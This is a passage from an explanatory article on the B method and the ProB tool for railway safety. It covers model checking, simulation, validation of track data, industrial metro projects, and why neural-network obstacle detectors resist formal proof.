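No shorter path exists, since each train needs two operations to get onto the track. A path like this is called a counterexample. It is usually easier to understand than an unproved obligation, because the engineer can replay it and watch the collision.

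### Twenty trains and eleven million states

The number of states grows quickly with the number of trains. If the track is empty, each of the n trains is either waiting or away, which gives 2ⁿ states. If one train is on the track, there are n possibilities for that train and 2ⁿ⁻¹ for the others. The total is

2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹

Each extra train slightly more than doubles the number of states. This is known as state explosion, and faster software only postpones the problem. Vu, for example, translates B models into Java or C++ programs that explore the states. These programs ran faster than ProB on most of the models tested, but even doubling the speed would not quite make up for one extra train.

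A better remedy is symmetry reduction, which avoids repeated work. States 2 and 3 in the table are the same except that t1 and t2 have swapped places. The machine never mentions a train by name, so whatever can happen from one of these states can happen from the other with the names swapped. Only the number of waiting trains and whether the track is occupied matter. Between 0 and n trains can be waiting when the track is empty, and between 0 and n − 1 when it is occupied, so the states fall into (n + 1) + n = 2n + 1 classes. Checking one state from each class is enough.

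| Trains | Reachable states | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 112 | 11 |
| 10 | 6,144 | 21 |
| 20 | 11,534,336 | 41 |
| 30 | 17,179,869,184 | 61 |

Leuschel and colleagues proved that this is safe for deferred sets. If a renaming f gives different trains different names, then any condition in the machine is true in a state exactly when it is true in the renamed state. They prove this separately for each way of building a formula in B. For an equation, for instance, two values are equal after the renaming only if they were equal before, because f never gives two trains the same name.

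The proof depends on the model not naming individual trains. If the engineer writes TRAIN = {express, local} and lets only the express enter when both trains are waiting, swapping the two changes what can happen, so ProB must not treat them as interchangeable.

Recognising that two states differ only by a renaming can be slow when they contain nested sets and relations. Leuschel and colleagues proposed permutation flooding, which avoids this. Whenever ProB finds a new state, it generates all the renamed versions and marks them as already processed. In a model of a scheduler with seven processes, this reduced the number of states to check from 297,473 to 169. The time fell much less, from 941 seconds to 168, because ProB still had to generate and store the renamed states.

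In *ProB gets Nauty*, Spermann and Leuschel avoid exploring states that are just renamings of each other. They convert each state into a graph, and a program called nauty computes a standard form of the graph that is the same for all renamings. ProB then explores only one state for each form. For 20 trains, it would explore 41 of the 11 million states. They also compared this with an approximate method, which was about twice as fast on many of their examples but can miss an error because it can mistake two different states for renamings of each other.

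### One size or every size

Even a complete check covers only the number of trains that ProB used. If ProB runs the faulty machine without "inside = ∅" with just one train, the check passes, because one train cannot collide with itself.

In an example from ProB's *Tutorial Complete Model Checking*, a machine adds and removes members of a set, and the invariant requires the set to have fewer than ten members. ProB picks a size of 3 for the underlying deferred set and finds no error. When the user sets the size to 10, it finds one. A proof doesn't depend on the chosen size. The prover has to show that a set with fewer than ten members still has fewer than ten after gaining one. This is false for a set of nine, so the proof fails immediately.

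The search may also be incomplete for the chosen size. By default, ProB computes only a limited number of ways to carry out each operation. In another example from the tutorial, a counter must not exceed 6, but a faulty operation can set it to any value from 1 to 7. With the limit at 5, ProB never tried 7, so it reported no error, but it did warn that it had not computed all the transitions. If an operation may choose any natural number, ProB tries only values up to a fixed maximum. If the user stops a search early, the states left in the queue are "open", and ProB's *Tutorial First Model Checking* warns that any of them may break the invariant or be a deadlock.

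Engineers therefore often model check small instances before they attempt a proof. Model checking finds many mistakes within seconds, before anyone spends days on a proof that could never succeed. Once the small instances are free of errors, the proof extends the result to every size.

### States that satisfy the invariant but never occur

ProB can also search for errors without starting from the initial state. In constraint-based invariant checking, it uses a constraint solver to look for any state that satisfies the invariant but from which a single operation breaks it. This corresponds closely to what a prover has to rule out.

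The version of enter(t) that tests a flag called busy, which was correct although its proof failed, shows the difference. The model checker finds nothing wrong with it. The constraint solver, however, can return this state:

waiting = {t1}, inside = {t2}, busy = FALSE

This state satisfies the invariant as written, and enter(t1) would put a second train on the track. The state cannot occur, but it shows the engineer that the invariant lacks the link between busy and inside.

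The search for deadlocks works in a similar way. Write A for the conditions on the constants, I for the invariant and G₁, …, Gₖ for the conditions under which each event is enabled. A deadlock that the invariant allows is a solution of

A ∧ I ∧ ¬G₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Gₖ

Hallerstede and Leuschel demonstrate constraint-based deadlock checking on a small model that finds the smallest number in a set s by discarding larger ones. The model checker found a deadlock when only one number was left. After they corrected the guard, the model checker found no deadlocks, but the constraint solver still found one in a state where s is empty. The model never reaches that state, because the smallest number found so far always stays in s. They added this fact to the invariant, and the solver no longer found a deadlock.

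The method began with a Bosch team's model of a car's cruise control. The model's deadlock condition filled more than 30 pages when written out. With this method, ProB typically found counterexamples in under two seconds, while model checking did not succeed.

If the constraint solver finds a solution, the proof will fail, though the state may be unreachable. If all the variables have finitely many possible values and ProB rules out every combination, that is a proof for the given size. If ProB reaches a time limit or searches only part of an infinite range without finding a solution, the question remains open.

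### Properties of whole runs

An invariant is about one state at a time. It cannot express that every waiting train eventually gets onto the track. For this, ProB accepts formulas in temporal logic, which has operators for the order of events. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "always from now on" and F means "at some point from now on". The requirement for t1 is

G (t1 ∈ waiting ⇒ F (t1 ∈ inside))

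The machine does not meet it, even though all its safety proofs succeed. In state 2 of the table, t1 is waiting. Then t2 arrives (state 4), enters (state 8) and leaves (state 2 again), and this can repeat forever while t1 waits. This loop is the counterexample. The engineers could replace the set of waiting trains with a queue, or add the assumption that the signallers will treat trains fairly.

A second logic, computation tree logic (CTL), can also express that something remains possible, for example that the line can be emptied from every state. This holds for the single track because each train can enter and leave in turn. Both kinds of check can cover infinitely long runs, but like the invariant check, they apply only to the number of trains in the search.

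### Pictures for people who don't read B

Few train drivers or traffic planners can tell from `waiting = {t1}` whether a model is right. VisB, a part of ProB, connects the model to a drawing. The user supplies the drawing as an SVG file, a common format for web graphics, and a second file with formulas that set the colour, position or other attributes of its parts. For the entrance signal, the formula for the colour could be

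IF inside = ∅ THEN "green" ELSE "red" END

ProB evaluates the formula again after every step, so the signal turns red when a train enters. The second file can also link a click on part of the drawing to an event. For example, clicking on a train could make it arrive.

Vu describes two ways to share such a picture with people who do not have ProB. One produces a web page of a single recorded run. The other translates the model itself into a web page where they can try their own scenarios and write comments.

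A picture helps people find missing or unwanted behaviour, but only in the situations they look at. A mistake in the formula that sets a colour can also make a correct model look wrong or a wrong one look correct.

### Adding time and chance

B does not specify how much time passes between two events, or which of several enabled events happens next. This is useful for safety proofs, because they then hold for any timing and any order. But the model alone is not enough to work out how long trains usually wait. SimB, a simulator built on ProB, adds the timing and the choice of events in a separate file and leaves the B model unchanged.

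The file consists of activations. A direct activation executes an event after a delay and can then trigger further activations. A probabilistic choice picks one of several activations at random. For the single track, with delays in milliseconds, the file could look like this:

```
{"activations": [
  {"id": "$initialise_machine", "execute": "$initialise_machine",
   "activating": "gap"},
  {"id": "gap", "chooseActivation": {"short": "0.8", "long": "0.2"}},
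  {"id": "short", "execute": "arrive", "after": 60000,
   "activating": ["gap", "go"], "activatingOnlyWhenExecuted": false},
  {"id": "long", "execute": "arrive", "after": 300000,
   "activating": ["gap", "go"], "activatingOnlyWhenExecuted": false},
  {"id": "go", "execute": "enter", "after": 10000, "activating": "out"},
  {"id": "out", "execute": "leave", "after": 90000, "activating": "go"}
]}
```

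The gap between arrivals is one minute with probability 0.8 and five minutes with probability 0.2. Ten seconds after an arrival or a departure, a waiting train tries to enter, and it leaves 90 seconds after entering. (The setting `false` keeps the arrivals going even at times when no train is available to arrive.)

SimB keeps a table of scheduled events. It jumps to the earliest one, has ProB execute it if it is enabled, and schedules whatever it triggers. SimB can only choose among the steps that the B model allows. Suppose the first two gaps are short. The first train arrives after 60 seconds, enters at 70 and is due to leave at 160. The second arrives at 120 and tries to enter at 130, but the precondition is false because the track is occupied, so nothing happens. The first train leaves at 160, and the second enters at 170.

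The user can watch a run in real time, together with a VisB picture, and can take part in it. Vu demonstrates this with a model of a car's exterior lights. A click moves the indicator lever, which starts a series of timed events that make the lights flash every 500 milliseconds until the next click.

The events can also come from an outside program. ProB's *SimB* documentation explains how to connect a reinforcement learning agent, a program that has learned by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Before each step, ProB sends the agent the list of enabled operations. The agent sends back its chosen operation, the delay before it takes effect, the resulting state, and whether the run is over. The B model can leave much of that state unspecified. In the documentation's motorway driving example, the operation for accelerating allows any new positions for the other cars, and the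 agent's program supplies the actual ones.

### How much a number of runs can show

SimB gathers statistics by Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times without waiting for the delays to pass in real time. The user defines when each run starts and ends and which property to check, for example that no train waits longer than ten minutes. SimB then counts the runs that satisfy the property.

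If a proportion p̂ of n independent runs has the property, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true probability is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

One of Vu's test cases is a model in which ten network nodes use random choices to elect a leader. In 10,000 runs, 99.46% of the elections finished within 250 steps. For these numbers, the formula gives an interval from 99.32% to 99.60%. Halving its width would take four times as many runs.

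SimB's own estimation check instead takes a desired value and a tolerance from the user, and tests whether the estimate is within that tolerance of the desired value. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of runs, so a tolerance of 0.1% does not mean that the estimate is accurate to 0.1%. SimB also offers hypothesis tests, in which the user enters a probability and a significance level, and SimB decides whether the runs are compatible with that probability.

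The formula for the interval doesn't work when no run fails, because it gives a width of zero, as if the failure probability were certainly 0. The rule for failure-free hours of testing applies instead, with runs in place of hours. After n runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability per run is below about 3/n. All 10,000 elections in Vu's test finished within 500 steps, so, with the same confidence, the probability of an election taking longer is below about 0.03%.

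If the model is slow to run, fewer runs are practical and the bound stays high. Vu also simulated a duel between 100 cowboys, where 100 runs took 28 minutes because SimB computed every possible step before picking one. Every duel ended within 250 shots, but with so few runs the probability of a longer one could still be as high as 3%. A simpler, more abstract model of the same duel allowed 10,000 runs in 13 seconds, which lowers the bound to 0.03%. Strictly, though, this lower bound applies only to the simpler model.

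All these figures also depend on the delays and probabilities that the user supplies in the SimB file. The simulated waiting times may be realistic if one arrival in five really comes after a long gap. But if the timetable changes and trains start to arrive in bunches, the real waiting times can be much longer. More runs with the old file would reduce the random error in the estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong.

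## What have B and ProB done on real railways?

### Metro software written in B

Line 14 of the Paris metro, the best-known use of B, opened in October 1998. Its train protection software locates the trains, works out how far each may go, and enforces the speed limit. Ter Beek and colleagues report that the software had more than 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations. People proved about 2,250 of the obligations (8.1%) by hand.

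The proofs replaced unit tests, which run each small piece of a program separately and compare the results with the expected ones. On Line 14, engineers wrote no unit tests for the proved components, and tested only the assembled software and the system as a whole. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that nobody found a bug in the software once the proof was complete, either in those tests or in more than twenty years of service.

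That is a good record, but it cannot confirm SIL 4. Suppose 50 trains ran 20 hours a day for 21 years, or about 7.7 million hours in total. If there were no failures in that time, the 3/λ rule would support a failure rate below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence, which is enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3.

The airport shuttle at Roissy, near Paris, has a larger B program. The table compares both with the 2015 train protection project, which had the 23,000 obligations mentioned earlier.

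| System | Lines of B | Proof obligations | Share proved by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 14 | over 115,000 | 27,800 | 8.1% |
| Roissy shuttle | 183,000 | 43,610 | 3.3% |
| Train protection project, 2015 | about 101,000 | 23,000 | 17% |

So the share of manual proofs has not fallen steadily over the years. Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, gives a lower figure for Line 14, with 83% of the proofs automatic. That is the same figure as for the 2015 project, so it may be a mix-up.

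Siemens, whose predecessor had built the Line 14 system, later used B on the Canarsie line of the New York subway. This was the first full American installation of communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their positions and receive permission to move by radio. It was more complex than Line 14 because trains with and without the new equipment shared the tracks. Leuschel quotes two Siemens engineers who concluded that "using B is cheaper when considering the whole development process". In the quoted passage, they give no figures and attribute the saving to the team's experience with B. A company new to B would also have to pay for training.

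Alstom's Urbalis 400, a CBTC product with B software, had reached more than 100 metro lines by 2020. Lecomte and colleagues put this at 1,250 km of track and a quarter of the world market for CBTC systems. Both manufacturers reuse their B models from one metro to the next, which spreads the proof work over several projects. They also use B only for the functions that need it. The 2015 project contained another 110,000 lines of handwritten code for parts that were not safety-critical.

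### A rule for the track data

Each new line that reuses the software needs its own data, such as where the signals are, how steep the track is and which routes cross. The proofs rely on these data. *Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB*, by Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues, gives the example of a Siemens algorithm that calculates stopping distances. Its proof assumes that no slope exceeds 5% in either direction. If the data for a new line include a slope of 6%, the proof no longer applies there, even though the program is unchanged.

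Data validation means checking the data against formal rules such as this one. In 2019 a French high-speed train passed through a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports that the French accident investigators then recommended that assessments of data validation explicitly use formal-proof tools, alongside testing and other verification.

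People used to do these checks by hand. Checking 100,000 items of data against 200 rules usually took more than six months, according to Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel (2012) in *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways*. Atelier B was little help with large tables. For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, it could not handle 80 of about 300 properties, and it sometimes ran out of memory while loading them. Its prover is designed to reason about unknown values, but these checks involve a very large number of known values. ProB suits the task better because it calculates with actual values.

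One of Lecomte and Germain's rules concerns balises, the beacons on the track from which a passing train reads its position. It comes from their work on the European Train Control System (ETCS), the common European standard for signalling and train protection. Balises are installed in groups, and two balises in the same group must be at least 5 metres apart. In simplified form, with positions in centimetres, the rule looks like this:

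```
FOR b1, b2
WHERE
  b1 ∈ BALISE  ∧  b2 ∈ BALISE  ∧  b1 ≠ b2  ∧
  group(b1) = group(b2)  ∧  edge(b1) = edge(b2)  ∧
  pos(b1) ≤ pos(b2)
VERIFY
  pos(b2) − pos(b1) ≥ 500
```

An edge is a stretch of track between two junctions or ends, and positions count from its start. The WHERE part selects the pairs to check, and the VERIFY part states what must be true of them. Suppose a group has three balises on one edge, A at 120 m, B at 123 m and C at 129 m:

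| b1 | b2 | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 m | counterexample |
| B | C | 6 m | passes |
| A | C | 9 m | passes |

ProB searches for all pairs that satisfy the WHERE part but not the VERIFY part. Here it finds A and B, and the tool puts their names into a prepared message, for example "Balises A and B are only 3 m apart". An engineer can look up both entries and correct the wrong one. If ProB completes the search without finding such a pair, the data satisfy the rule. Unlike with model checking, no doubt remains about larger instances, because ProB has all the data for the line. Lecomte and Germain's version of the rule takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database.

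A small slip in a rule can hide errors, however. The condition pos(b1) ≤ pos(b2) puts each pair in order, so that ProB does not normally report it twice. If the engineer writes < instead of ≤, two balises entered at exactly the same position drop out of the search, and the worst possible violation passes. Lecomte and colleagues explain that independent engineers therefore read every rule and test it on data containing each kind of error it should detect. This takes work, since some rules run to ten pages. (The balise rule began as a language model's draft, a practice discussed later.)

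Data can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If a slope of 6% appears in the table as 3%, only a comparison with the real track will reveal the error.

### Four errors in the San Juan data

In July 2008 Siemens sent the ProB group in Düsseldorf the San Juan models, 23,000 lines of B in 79 files, to see whether ProB could handle them. The group first had to write a new parser and a faster way of storing large sets. By December ProB could process the harder of the two models that Siemens wanted analysed, and it reported four errors. Siemens had not mentioned any, so the group initially suspected a bug in ProB, but the errors were genuine. The main check took 17 minutes, compared with about a month of one person's work by hand.

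Accounts differ on whether ProB found anything new. Ter Beek and colleagues describe a first test in which Siemens had deliberately corrupted the data and expected three errors. In their account, ProB found four, including a real defect that the manual review had missed. Falampim and colleagues, who include members of the Düsseldorf group, write that Siemens had already found the same four errors by hand. If both accounts describe the same trial, the second seems more reliable because it comes from participants, and it shows only that ProB matched the manual check much faster.

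Later projects provide clearer evidence. Siemens built a tool called RDV around ProB, which reduced the time for checking a project's data from two or three days to two or three hours. Falampim and colleagues list the results for the latest version of each line's data, which add up as follows:

| Data | Checks | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Algiers line 1 | 2,348 | 22 |
| São Paulo line 4 | 4,395 | 19 |
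| Paris line 1, trackside control | 9,018 | 28 |
| Paris line 1, supervision | 2,024 | 12 |
| Roissy shuttle extension | 3,033 | 0 |

ProB gave a definite answer to every check on the trackside data for São Paulo, Paris and Algiers, and on the Roissy extension. A failed check means that the data break a stated property, which is not always dangerous. Some of the São Paulo failures involved properties that the engineers had disabled in Atelier B because they crashed its prover. Examination showed that the problem was not critical. Siemens confirmed the 12 failures in the Paris supervision data by manual inspection.

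### Checking the checker

Other companies have similar tools, most of them developed by CLEARSY:

| Tool | User | Role of ProB |
|---|---|---|
| RDV | Siemens | Checks the rules |
| DTVT | Alstom | Checks the rules |
| Rubin | Thales | Checks the rules |
| Dave | General Electric | Checks the rules |
| CLEARSY Data Solver (Caval) | Various | Checks the rules |
| OVADO | RATP, the Paris transport operator | Checks the results of another program, PredicateB |

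OVADO uses two programs because a bug in one checker can go unnoticed. An engineer who investigates a false counterexample from ProB will see that the data are correct, but if ProB misses a real counterexample, the data pass and nobody has a reason to look. When two teams have written their checkers independently, an error stays hidden only if both programs miss it.

For the same reason, the Düsseldorf group developed its own second checker, pyB. *Checking Computations of Formal Method Tools* (2014) reports that pyB confirmed ProB's results for many simple machines and some industrial ones, but still had performance problems.

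ProB also partly guards against its own bugs by evaluating each property twice, once trying to show it is true and once trying to show it is false. A property passes only if the first attempt succeeds and the second fails. If both succeed, ProB has a bug. This check can reveal a mistake in how ProB handles "and" or "for all", but not a mistake in addition, because both attempts use the same code for addition.

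Siemens wanted further evidence before it relied on ProB without Atelier B, so the group ran more than a thousand unit tests and used ProB to search for counterexamples to known mathematical laws. The search found errors in ProB and two errors in the Prolog compiler it runs on. Comparing ProB's parser with Atelier B's revealed 26 mistakes in the English manuals for Atelier B, though the French manuals were correct.

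EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, classifies tools by the harm their errors can do. A code generator belongs to class T3 because an error in it can put a fault into the program that runs on the train. Class T2 is for tools that help test or verify a product, which can fail to reveal an error but cannot directly create one in the running software. A data validator fits class T2 because it reads the track data and writes a report without changing the data.

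The certificates cover this use:

- **CLEARSY Data Solver.** It combines CLEARSY's rule engine, Caval, with ProB. According to CLEARSY's *The safety-critical data validation tool is certified T2 SIL4* (2021), the certification body Certifer has certified it as a T2 tool for software up to SIL 4. CLEARSY (2025) announced that a newer version had renewed the certification.
- **ProB itself.** Leuschel's entry for ProB on the website of railML, a standard format for exchanging railway data, lists it as certified to T2 for SIL 1 to SIL 4, "for several data validation applications". Its import of railML files has a separate certificate.

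Neither T2 certificate covers using ProB to run a model in an operating railway, or using SimB to estimate probabilities. An error while ProB is running the model could send a train the wrong command, which is a different risk from missing a bad entry in a table.

### Real trains under a B model

ProB has nevertheless controlled real trains, in a 2017 demonstration of ETCS Hybrid Level 3, a concept for running trains closer together. Railways divide their tracks into sections with equipment that detects whether a train is there, and usually let only one train into each section at a time. Hybrid Level 3 divides these sections into virtual subsections and uses the trains' radio reports to work out which subsections are free. A second train can then enter a section behind the first, without new trackside equipment.

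In June 2017 Thales asked the Düsseldorf group for a working version by December. *Using a Formal B Model at Runtime in a Demonstration*, by Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues, describes the three ways they considered building it. They chose to run the model itself. Programming it by hand would have meant maintaining both a model and a program while the specification kept changing, and generating code would have required refining the model down to B0, which they had no time to do.

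Whenever a detector changed state or a train reported its position, the surrounding software called the matching B operation. ProB then calculated the model's new state, and the software passed any changed signals to Thales's radio block centre, the computer that gives trains permission to move. Two people worked on the model and three on the connections and the display. The demonstration took place on a test track in England, with both simulated and real trains. The project finished on time and within budget.

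In one six-minute run, ProB took between 0.03 and 0.14 seconds to respond to each event, except for one response of 0.31 seconds. That was fast enough for the demonstration because trains typically report their positions only every few seconds. A product would also need a guaranteed maximum response time, which measurements from a short run cannot provide. The team did not prove the model safe.

The greater benefit may have been that the work exposed errors in the specification. One was in the rule for "ghost trains", meaning trains or other obstacles that the detectors notice but that have not identified themselves by radio. When a free section becomes occupied, the rule classifies the occupant as a ghost train if no train has permission to be there *or* no known train is located there. But when an ordinary train enters, the detector usually reacts before the train sends its next position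 report. For a moment no known train is located there, so the system classifies the ordinary train as a ghost. Hansen and colleagues argued that the "or" should be "and".

A mistake of this kind causes delays, but another was dangerous. The group found a sequence of events after which a train without radio contact stood on a subsection marked as free. The system could then have given a following train permission to enter that subsection.

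The number of issues reported varies by source and date. Hansen and colleagues reported more than 30. *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024), the Düsseldorf group's final report on the KI-LOK project, gives a figure of over 40 errors. In a 2021 talk, Leuschel mentioned over 50 issues across several versions of the specification. None of the three sources includes a count of those that could have caused an accident.

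### Costs, expertise and adoption

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the tools. Lecomte works for CLEARSY, which sells them, Leuschel leads the development of ProB, and Siemens reported on its own projects. They know the details better than most outsiders could, but companies that tried B and gave up had less reason to write about it. In *Formal Methods and Tools Applied in the Railway Domain*, ter Beek (2024) summarises a review of 328 papers on formal methods in railways, finds that many contain only examples or reports of experience, and calls for controlled experiments.

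None of the accounts above compares the costs of two similar teams building the same system, one with B and one without. The most concrete comparison is between two projects that both used formal models. CLEARSY took about two years to analyse the signalling of New York's Flushing line in Event-B. According to Lecomte and colleagues, a second New York project needed half the effort because it could reuse the models.

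B also requires people who can work with it. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical team as software engineers who can handle abstraction, plus a "local guru" who usually has a PhD. They say that introductory courses and close support in the first months are enough to set up such a team. In a usability study that ter Beek reports, railway professionals with no experience of formal methods gave ProB 62 and Atelier B 46, on a scale where 52 means "OK" and 73 "good". They based their answers on 15-minute demonstrations, so the scores reflect first impressions.

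In Lecomte and colleagues' experience, companies adopt formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make some task about ten times faster. For Line 14, that customer was RATP. Data validation spread because of its speed, and it also lets software developers keep working as before. Standards may now add to the pressure, since Lecomte and Germain note that EN 50716, the successor to EN 50128, highly recommends formal methods even for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

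Ter Beek and colleagues say that industrial use of classical B has declined outside the railways, partly because of the expertise required and the cost of proof. Event-B has had setbacks there too. In a project with the chip manufacturer STMicroelectronics, CLEARSY developed a way to turn an Event-B specification into a circuit design. The resulting circuit passed its tests and was about as large as one designed by hand. But one model took 190 rounds of revision, the work tied up CLEARSY's best specialists, and the technique did not catch on.

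## Why can a perception network not be proved correct like a B program?

The projects described above all started from rules that engineers could write down, such as one train per section, no slope above 5%, and balises at least 5 metres apart. Nobody knows how to write the corresponding rule for a network that detects obstacles in camera images.

### No formula for an obstacle

Suppose the camera's images are 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, with three colour values per pixel. Each image is then a list of 6,220,800 numbers between 0 and 255. In B, the network's task could be specified like this:

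```
stop ← look(img) =
  PRE img ∈ 1..6220800 → 0..255
  THEN stop := bool(img ∈ OBSTACLE_IMAGES) END
```

The operation `look` returns TRUE exactly when the image belongs to the set OBSTACLE_IMAGES. B allows engineers to declare such a set without listing its members, as the single-track machine did with TRAIN. The single-track proofs worked for any set of trains, but whether a network implements `look` depends on which images are in OBSTACLE_IMAGES. To prove that it does, a prover would need a formula that separates images with an obstacle from images without one. Labelled examples give the answer for only some thousands of images.

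An image doesn't always determine whether someone is on the track, because a person hidden by thick fog can produce the same image as an empty track in that fog. *Beyond object identification*, a 2024 study of how train drivers judge the risk of collision, points out that the railway could hardly operate if trains made an emergency stop for every potential obstacle. The system must therefore also decide whether a person near the track is at risk, which even a perfect definition of "person" would not settle.

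The final report of the KI-LOK project (April 2021 to September 2024), by Leuschel and colleagues, also concludes that the correctness of obstacle detection cannot be described mathematically. *A Formal Model of Train Control with AI-Based Obstacle Detection* (Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues, 2023) gives two requirements from the project's case study. The first, that the perception system must recognise signals, points, wagons and people "better than a human", cannot be written in B. The second can be, because it assumes that the system recognises everything correctly and requires only that the train then never derail, enter a blocked section or hit an obstacle.

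The Düsseldorf group therefore modelled only the system around the network, including the decision to brake. It left the assurance of the network itself to tests and robustness checks. (The certificate checker covers only a few signs with simple shapes.)

The model still needs to allow for every kind of mistake the network can make. Roßbach and Leuschel use the four standard outcomes for signs, and the B model groups them slightly differently:

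| What is there | What the network reports | Outcome | In the B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Stop sign | True positive | Correct detection |
| Stop sign | "Track free" sign | False positive | Wrong detection |
| No sign | Some sign | False positive | Wrong detection |
| Some sign | Nothing | False negative | Sign ignored |
| No sign | Nothing | True negative | No event |

The danger of a mistake can depend on what else the network detects. Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues give the example of points that are still moving. The signal always shows stop while the points move, so missing the points is harmless if the network detects the signal, but if it misses both, the train can derail.

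### Millions of numbers and no design

Even with a specification, a perception network would still lack the chain of refinements that a B program has. In the B program, a reviewer who asks why enter(t) sets busy to TRUE can find the reason in the gluing invariant.

Training produces nothing like this. It repeatedly changes each parameter slightly, in whichever direction brings the network's answers closer to the labels. Roßbach and Leuschel went through their training images 200 times, in batches of 16. The result is millions of numbers, none with a stated purpose.

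Engineers can read every number in a perception network, although people often call it a black box. They could even specify its arithmetic in B and prove that the code multiplies and adds correctly. But this would only show that the computer runs the network as trained, not why a network with these particular numbers should detect a person on the track.

In *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a presentation for the International Union of Railways, Henon (2025) notes that the railway standard EN 50716 expects each part of the software to match its detailed specification, but a network has a "new and unknown design after training". CLEARSY likewise states in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) that analysing the safety of software requires knowing its algorithms.

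Changes to a network are also harder to control than changes to a B program. If an engineer corrects leave(t) without changing the invariant, the proofs for enter(t) remain valid. But retraining the network with added pictures of snow may change any of its parameters, so earlier test results no longer apply to the network that will run on the train.

### Three billion hours

Without a proof, the safety argument has to rely much more on testing. At its strictest, the railway range for SIL 4 allows 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. By the 3/λ rule, confirming a rate below that with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure, which would take the fleet of 100 trains considered earlier about 4,100 years.

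Published error rates are far from this. In 2025, Roßbach and Leuschel tested three versions of their sign detector on 45,472 generated images. Without any further checks, between 6% and 30% of the detections were wrong, and the networks missed between 29% and 36% of the signs. Henon reports about 90% accuracy for a network that finds the track ahead.

Neither result shows the best that networks can do. Henon's network was a proof of concept, trained on only 650 images from a train simulation game. Leuschel and colleagues say they did not aim for very good results, because they needed a network that made mistakes in order to study their checking methods. But *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* had already found in 2022 that machine learning performance was far from what safety objectives required, in one railway example and one car example. Roßbach and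 Leuschel still say the accuracy of AI models is typically too low for train perception.

Even a network that made no mistakes on 45,472 independent images would lack the evidence. By the same rule, this result would only show that its error rate is below about one in 15,000 images.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every error were a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour would allow about 3 errors in 100 trillion images.

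But many errors are harmless, and a train's camera photographs the same signal many times as the train approaches, so a network that misses the signal in one image may find it in the next. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives an example from aviation. A network checks images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the pilots if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of 12 images. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, a fairly loose limit because the pilots are also looking for signs.

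The system fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

Σ (12 choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

For p = 0.1, this is about 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 operations, so a network that misses one image in ten would comfortably meet the target. By the same formula, a miss rate of 2% per image would give less than one failure in a billion approaches.

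These results assume that errors occur independently from one image to the next. Consecutive images show almost the same scene, so whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. The trained network adds no randomness either, since it always gives the same answer to the same image.

Suppose low sun makes the network miss the sign in every image on 1% of approaches, and the network makes no mistakes on the others. Its miss rate per image is 1%, a tenth of the rate in Pai's example. But the system fails on 1% of approaches, which is 50 times the rate the target allows.

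| Network | Misses per image | Failures per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10% | 0.005% |
| Misses all 12 images or none | 1% | 1% |
| Target | – | 0.02% |

Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He argues that engineers may still use the formula to set a requirement for the network, but must not use it to show that the finished system meets its target, which requires tests on realistic sequences of images.

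Correlation also reduces the value of large test sets. Pai calculates that measuring the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points takes at least 26,393 independent images, under a cautious bound that allows one chance in a thousand of a larger error. A camera taking ten images a second collects that many in 44 minutes, but images from one sunny morning are correlated and provide very little evidence about the miss rate in fog.

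### What solvers can prove about a network

Most proofs about the network itself concern local robustness, the stability under small changes mentioned at the start. Take an image x, a network N and a small number ε. The network is robust at x if

N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε

Testing every such x′ is impossible, so solvers calculate with ranges. Suppose one unit of the network computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The solver passes these ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible final score for "stop" is above the highest possible final score for every other answer, the network must answer "stop" for all the images.

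Simple ranges become too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6, the computed range for a − a is −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Better solvers preserve some of these dependencies by using linear formulas instead of ranges. If the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into cases. For example, they treat negative and positive values of 2a − b separately, since the unit's output is 0 when 2a − b is negative. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are difficult to verify.

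Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered the annual solver competition, up from eight in 2025. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear formulas with splitting and runs on graphics processors. The 2026 benchmarks include a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, and VGGNet16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, more than five times as many as the largest of the Düsseldorf sign detectors. Size alone is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2023, when Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues knew of no method that could handle the kind of networks and properties they needed. However, solvers cannot necessarily prove every property of a large network in the benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

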